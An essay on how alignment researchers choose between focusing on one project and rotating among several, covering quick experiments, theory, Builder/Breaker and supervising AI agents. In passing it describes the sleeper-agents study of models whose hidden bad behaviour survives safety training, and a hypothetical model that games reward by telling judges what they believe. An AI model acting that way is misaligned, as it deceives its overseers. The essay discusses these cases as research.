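In a 2024 interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, Ethan Perez, who works on model robustness at Anthropic, explained how he chooses projects. Sometimes he starts from a problem and looks for an approach. At other times he notices a technique that seems to work and figures out what it is useful for as he pursues it. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue, so he has spent little time on any project he drops at this point.

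He considers it a red flag if an experiment takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and see the result in the morning. He thinks it is worse if the first result needs a month of preparation, though he would make an exception for an outstanding idea. Short experiments make a second project less necessary, since there is little waiting and failures show up quickly. A researcher whose training runs take a week can use the wait for other work.

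Perez finds projects most dangerous when they make some progress, but too slowly, and never produce a clear result. Continuing always looks useful, so he keeps in mind what else he could be doing. Having an alternative also makes leaving emotionally easier, because he is moving to something that excites him more.

One researcher was spending about 20 per cent of his time on a side project, a set of tests for bad traits such as a stated desire for power. A data-labelling company wrote the test questions, and each round took about a week. He became convinced that a language model could write them, spent a weekend trying, and ended up with so many working tests that he dropped his main project. Schulman's untested suggestion of spending one day a week on something different would allow for the same kind of discovery.

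### Why beginners should not split their time

Perez nevertheless advises most junior researchers against working on two projects at once. Each project takes a fixed amount of time every week for meetings, reading and keeping up with the code, and it takes more for someone new to the field. He guesses that a beginner who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, that one who spends 30 gets ten useful hours, and that beyond this the contribution grows faster than the hours spent.

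On those figures, a beginner who works 60 hours a week gets at least 40 useful hours from one project and only 20 from two. Even if she were blocked half the time on a single project, she would still get 20 useful hours, as many as from two. An experienced researcher, with perhaps five hours of overhead per project, would get 55 useful hours from one project and 50 from two, so a second project would take away only five useful hours and give her something to work on when the first was blocked.

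A beginner can still learn about alternatives by talking to people and writing a two-page outline of another project. If the outline interests others, Perez suggests that she pause her main project for a week, test the riskiest part of the new one, and then choose between them.

A researcher with no alternative in mind can spend too long on one idea. In *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan recalls spending a month, around the end of 2016, on a neural network that processed sentences as trees. He spent most of that time struggling with software. He thinks he would have treated these problems as evidence against the idea if it had not felt like the only machine-learning idea he would ever have.

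Chan had another failure that a second project would not have prevented. He spent several months on a method that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate their own uncertainty. A few months later, an engineer found that many algorithms of this kind, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. A small test at the start could have spared Chan most of that work.

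A researcher who seems stuck on an experimental project may just be at an early stage of it. At first she may have no hypothesis and no obvious next step, because she doesn't yet know which questions are worth asking. She can run many quick, varied experiments, and needs to worry only if she has stopped learning from them. Later, when she is testing a specific hypothesis, a clear negative result is a natural point to switch to another problem. It helps to write up her results before switching, since people often notice a missing experiment only when they try to explain the others.

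### Whether quick projects are mediocre projects

One reader of the interview objected that Perez simply does what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The reader called this "a recipe for very mediocre projects" and said that such projects would reliably produce publications, but that somebody else would probably have done them anyway.

Perez replied that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or people to carry them out. He thinks some existing research agendas are promising and that a fast worker might double the amount of good work on one of them. He accepted that his method is wrong for anyone who finds those agendas unpromising.

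The objection matters for rotation because a quick experiment tests only an idea that somebody already has. A researcher can move efficiently between existing ideas for years without making progress if all of them are bad. But if some are good, ignoring them all to look for a deeper one may waste just as many years.

Perez doesn't recommend constant experiments for every kind of work. He says experiments can rarely settle what a team should try to demonstrate. His colleague Evan Hubinger once spent a week thinking about which kinds of misbehaving model the team should build. That week contributed to their study of "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that survived safety training.

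### When theory gives no signal

A theorist has no overnight experiment to check in the morning. Chan thinks theory can also give real feedback, but only once it is detailed enough for someone to prove new, non-trivial theorems about the idea, and inventing a formalism isn't enough by itself. Before that point, a theorist can refine a definition for six months without discovering that it leaves out what matters.

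There are few first-hand accounts of alignment researchers getting stuck on a problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked mainly on alignment theory, told its supporters in December 2020 that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. That gives some idea of how long a group of theorists can take to judge its research directions, but not of what each researcher did when stuck.

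In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt, who worked on alignment for about a decade, advises researchers to "dwell in the fundamental questions" for as long as it takes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can. This advice seems to favor staying with one problem, though the essay also recommends a rhythm of work and breaks built around a game called Builder/Breaker, in which the builder proposes a way to make a safe and useful AI and the breaker tries to show why it can't work.

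The Alignment Research Center used the same game in its 2021 report on getting models to reveal what they know. Suppose the builder proposes to make a model honest by rewarding every answer that human judges think is true. The breaker describes a model that has learned to predict what the judges will believe. This model gives the same answers as an honest one when the judges are right and earns more reward when they are wrong. Training would therefore favour it over the honest model, and the builder has to start again.

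A researcher can both write proposals and try to break them. tsvibt suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else, then coming up with one or two new proposals and breaking those along with some from the literature. The suggestion is to do this five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. Beginners should mostly attack complete proposals, because someone who works on one component can push the difficulty into another without noticing.

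For a theorist, breaking a proposal is roughly the equivalent of a failed overnight run. It gives her a definite result and a good place to stop. It helps less in deciding whether to leave the whole problem, since she could break fifty proposals and still not know whether the next one would work.

tsvibt also gives a practical reason to have other work. The most important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, and so attract less funding, fewer collaborators and fewer jobs. More easily understood work can make up for some of this. But the essay warns against taking a job on something loosely related and persuading oneself that it addresses the hard part. It is better to admit that the price of working on the hard part is too high.

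The essay gives no evidence for this advice, and says so. Its writer also thinks that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. A decade of experience is a good reason to trust the writer's description of the work, but a weaker reason to believe that working this way will succeed.

### Years of thought by one mind, or many approaches at once

Alignment researchers disagree about whether more people can speed up the core theoretical work. Some think much of it is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. They compare it to general relativity, or to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which they think required one person to spend years reworking the basic concepts. They have also noticed that strong new theorists tend to pursue their own directions, so they don't speed up anyone else's work.

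Others see those separate directions as an advantage, because nobody knows which one is right. If most approaches are worth little and a very few are worth a great deal, the value of the best one the field finds can grow almost in proportion to the number it tries.

The disagreement depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of working, and one person needs ten years of continuous work to find out whether an approach works. If ten researchers take one each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent. If all ten work together and are only twice as fast as one person, they finish two approaches in ten years, for a chance of about 10 per cent. But if dangerous AI arrives in eight years, the ten separate researchers finish nothing, while the team finishes one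 approach, for a 5 per cent chance.

Uncertainty about every approach can be a good reason for the field to pursue several, and that variety comes from researchers who each stay with a different one. A researcher who divides ten years equally between two approaches finishes neither, so the same uncertainty can be a bad reason for one person to split their time.

Rotation makes sense for her if bad approaches can be recognised early. Suppose a year of work exposes 80 per cent of the bad approaches and never rejects a good one. She would then need about four one-year trials, on average, to find an approach that passes, and that approach would have a 21 per cent chance of working instead of 5 per cent. People who believe in long serial thought doubt that a year is enough to understand an approach well enough to reject it, for the same reasons that support immersion. Those who like Builder/Breaker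 expect many proposals to fail within days. Both groups could be right, because an approach's fatal flaw can be much easier to see than its strengths.

### Whether one missing concept blocks everything

The 40 per cent in the example also depends on the approaches succeeding or failing independently. If all ten need the same missing idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5 per cent, however many people try them. Similarly, a second problem saves a blocked researcher idle time only if the same obstacle doesn't block both problems.

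An alignment researcher who switches projects when she gets stuck may meet the same obstacle on the next one. Rewarding a model for truthful answers, training a second model to catch its lies, and reading the truth from the model's internal activity look like different projects. But to use any of them on questions that people can't check, she needs a way to distinguish what is true from what people would believe. If the lack of one has stopped her on the first project, it will probably stop her on the other two.

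A researcher can check whether her problems are all stuck on the same missing concept by writing down, for each problem, the one result that would let her continue, and comparing the answers. tsvibt similarly recommends responding to every failed proposal by guessing a sweeping rule, such as that no proposal can work unless it does a certain thing, and then looking for a counterexample. Steinhardt warns against concluding too much from one failure, but here the rule is only a guess to test. If she finds no counterexample and the rule covers every problem on her list, she needs a different kind of second problem, such as measuring how often present-day models mislead people on questions with known answers, which doesn't require the missing concept.

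Practical obstacles are less likely to block all of a researcher's work when it is spread across several problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes what happened after the company restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons on 7 August 2026. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Use on other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures measure computing power rather than people's hours, but colleagues also reported that researchers found other uses for the computing power. They could do this because the restriction applied to only one type of model.

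### What agents change

AI agents make it easier to keep several lines of research moving because they can write code, run it and respond to the results with little help. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people were comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly.

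OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A researcher can therefore have an agent build and run an experiment on one problem while thinking about another.

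If a researcher starts four such tasks and each has a 46 per cent chance of needing no help, independently of the others, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will need her help. Agents also take over some parts of research much more than others. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote at OpenAI up to August, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. An experimentalist with five lines of work has to make that decision for all five. A theorist looking for the right concept may have little for agents to do until she finds it.

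### The cost of supervising them

People's attention now limits how much agents get done. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

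The study covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how alignment researchers spend their days. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the study never addresses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much for someone working on a hard problem. Leaving an agent waiting for two hours delays one experiment, but a researcher who answers it at once may lose track of an argument she has spent all morning building.

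By a rough calculation, a few agents can fill a researcher's day. Suppose each agent works for an hour and then needs 20 minutes of her time to read the result and set the next task. Four agents would take up all her working hours. If she also loses ten minutes each time remembering what the agent was doing, three would be enough. To keep half the day for her own thinking, she could run at most two, and only if she lost no time switching. She could run more if agents worked alone for longer, though she would then probably have more to read each time.

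The software specialist Snijder (2026) writes in *Week 37* that he now runs at most two coding agents at a time. He set this limit after starting six on separate small jobs. Some of them edited the same files, and he got a fraction of the work he expected and spent an afternoon cleaning up. He now gives each session a name and a colour, which cut the time he needs to switch between them from half a minute to a second. He used one session at a time for the book he was writing, which needed his full attention.

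Better tools can reduce the burden, at least for programmers. In *ParallelPilot*, Hosn (2026) gave 16 people a planning screen, a log and a dashboard for their coding agents. With these tools, they completed 63 per cent more short tasks, supervised about one more agent at their busiest, and switched context less. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong. That is a serious weakness for research, where the hardest part of supervision is often noticing that an experiment no longer answers the question. Short coding tasks are also weak evidence of how it feels to follow four uncertain projects for a month.

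### Trying old problems on new models

New models also give researchers a reason to reopen problems they have shelved. Perez encourages his collaborators to try each new capability as soon as it appears, because hardly anybody has explored it yet. For example, a new model might make it much easier to run experiments on debate, a method in which models argue and a judge decides between them. He would pause another project for a week to test this. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that staff at Anthropic start on harder problems as soon as they have a new model.

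The mathematician Sébastien Bubeck and his graduate students had been stuck on one problem for years when he gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5, which solved it after two days. A story like this doesn't show how often retrying an old problem with a new model succeeds, because Bubeck works for OpenAI and people seldom publicise the failures.

Better models can also make a conceptual problem testable. In December 2024, Chan reviewed advice he had written two years earlier and found that many conceptual projects of 2022 had become experimental. A researcher who had shelved such a project because she could only speculate about it might now be able to run a test. tsvibt would probably reply that this applies to the easier questions, since people who study only what they can measure or formalise are searching where it is easiest to look.

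Retrying shelved problems with a new model can be worthwhile even when each attempt will probably fail. Suppose a researcher has 20 such problems, needs an hour to set the model to work on each, and gives each a 2 per cent chance of success. Twenty hours of work then gives her a 33 per cent chance of solving at least one. But if the model returns a convincing wrong answer to half of them, and she needs a day to find each mistake, she will spend another ten days checking. She should start with problems whose answers she can check quickly, such as a conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, or an experiment that failed only because the old model couldn't follow the instructions. A new proposal for aligning AGI would be near the end of her list, because she would have to find its flaws herself.
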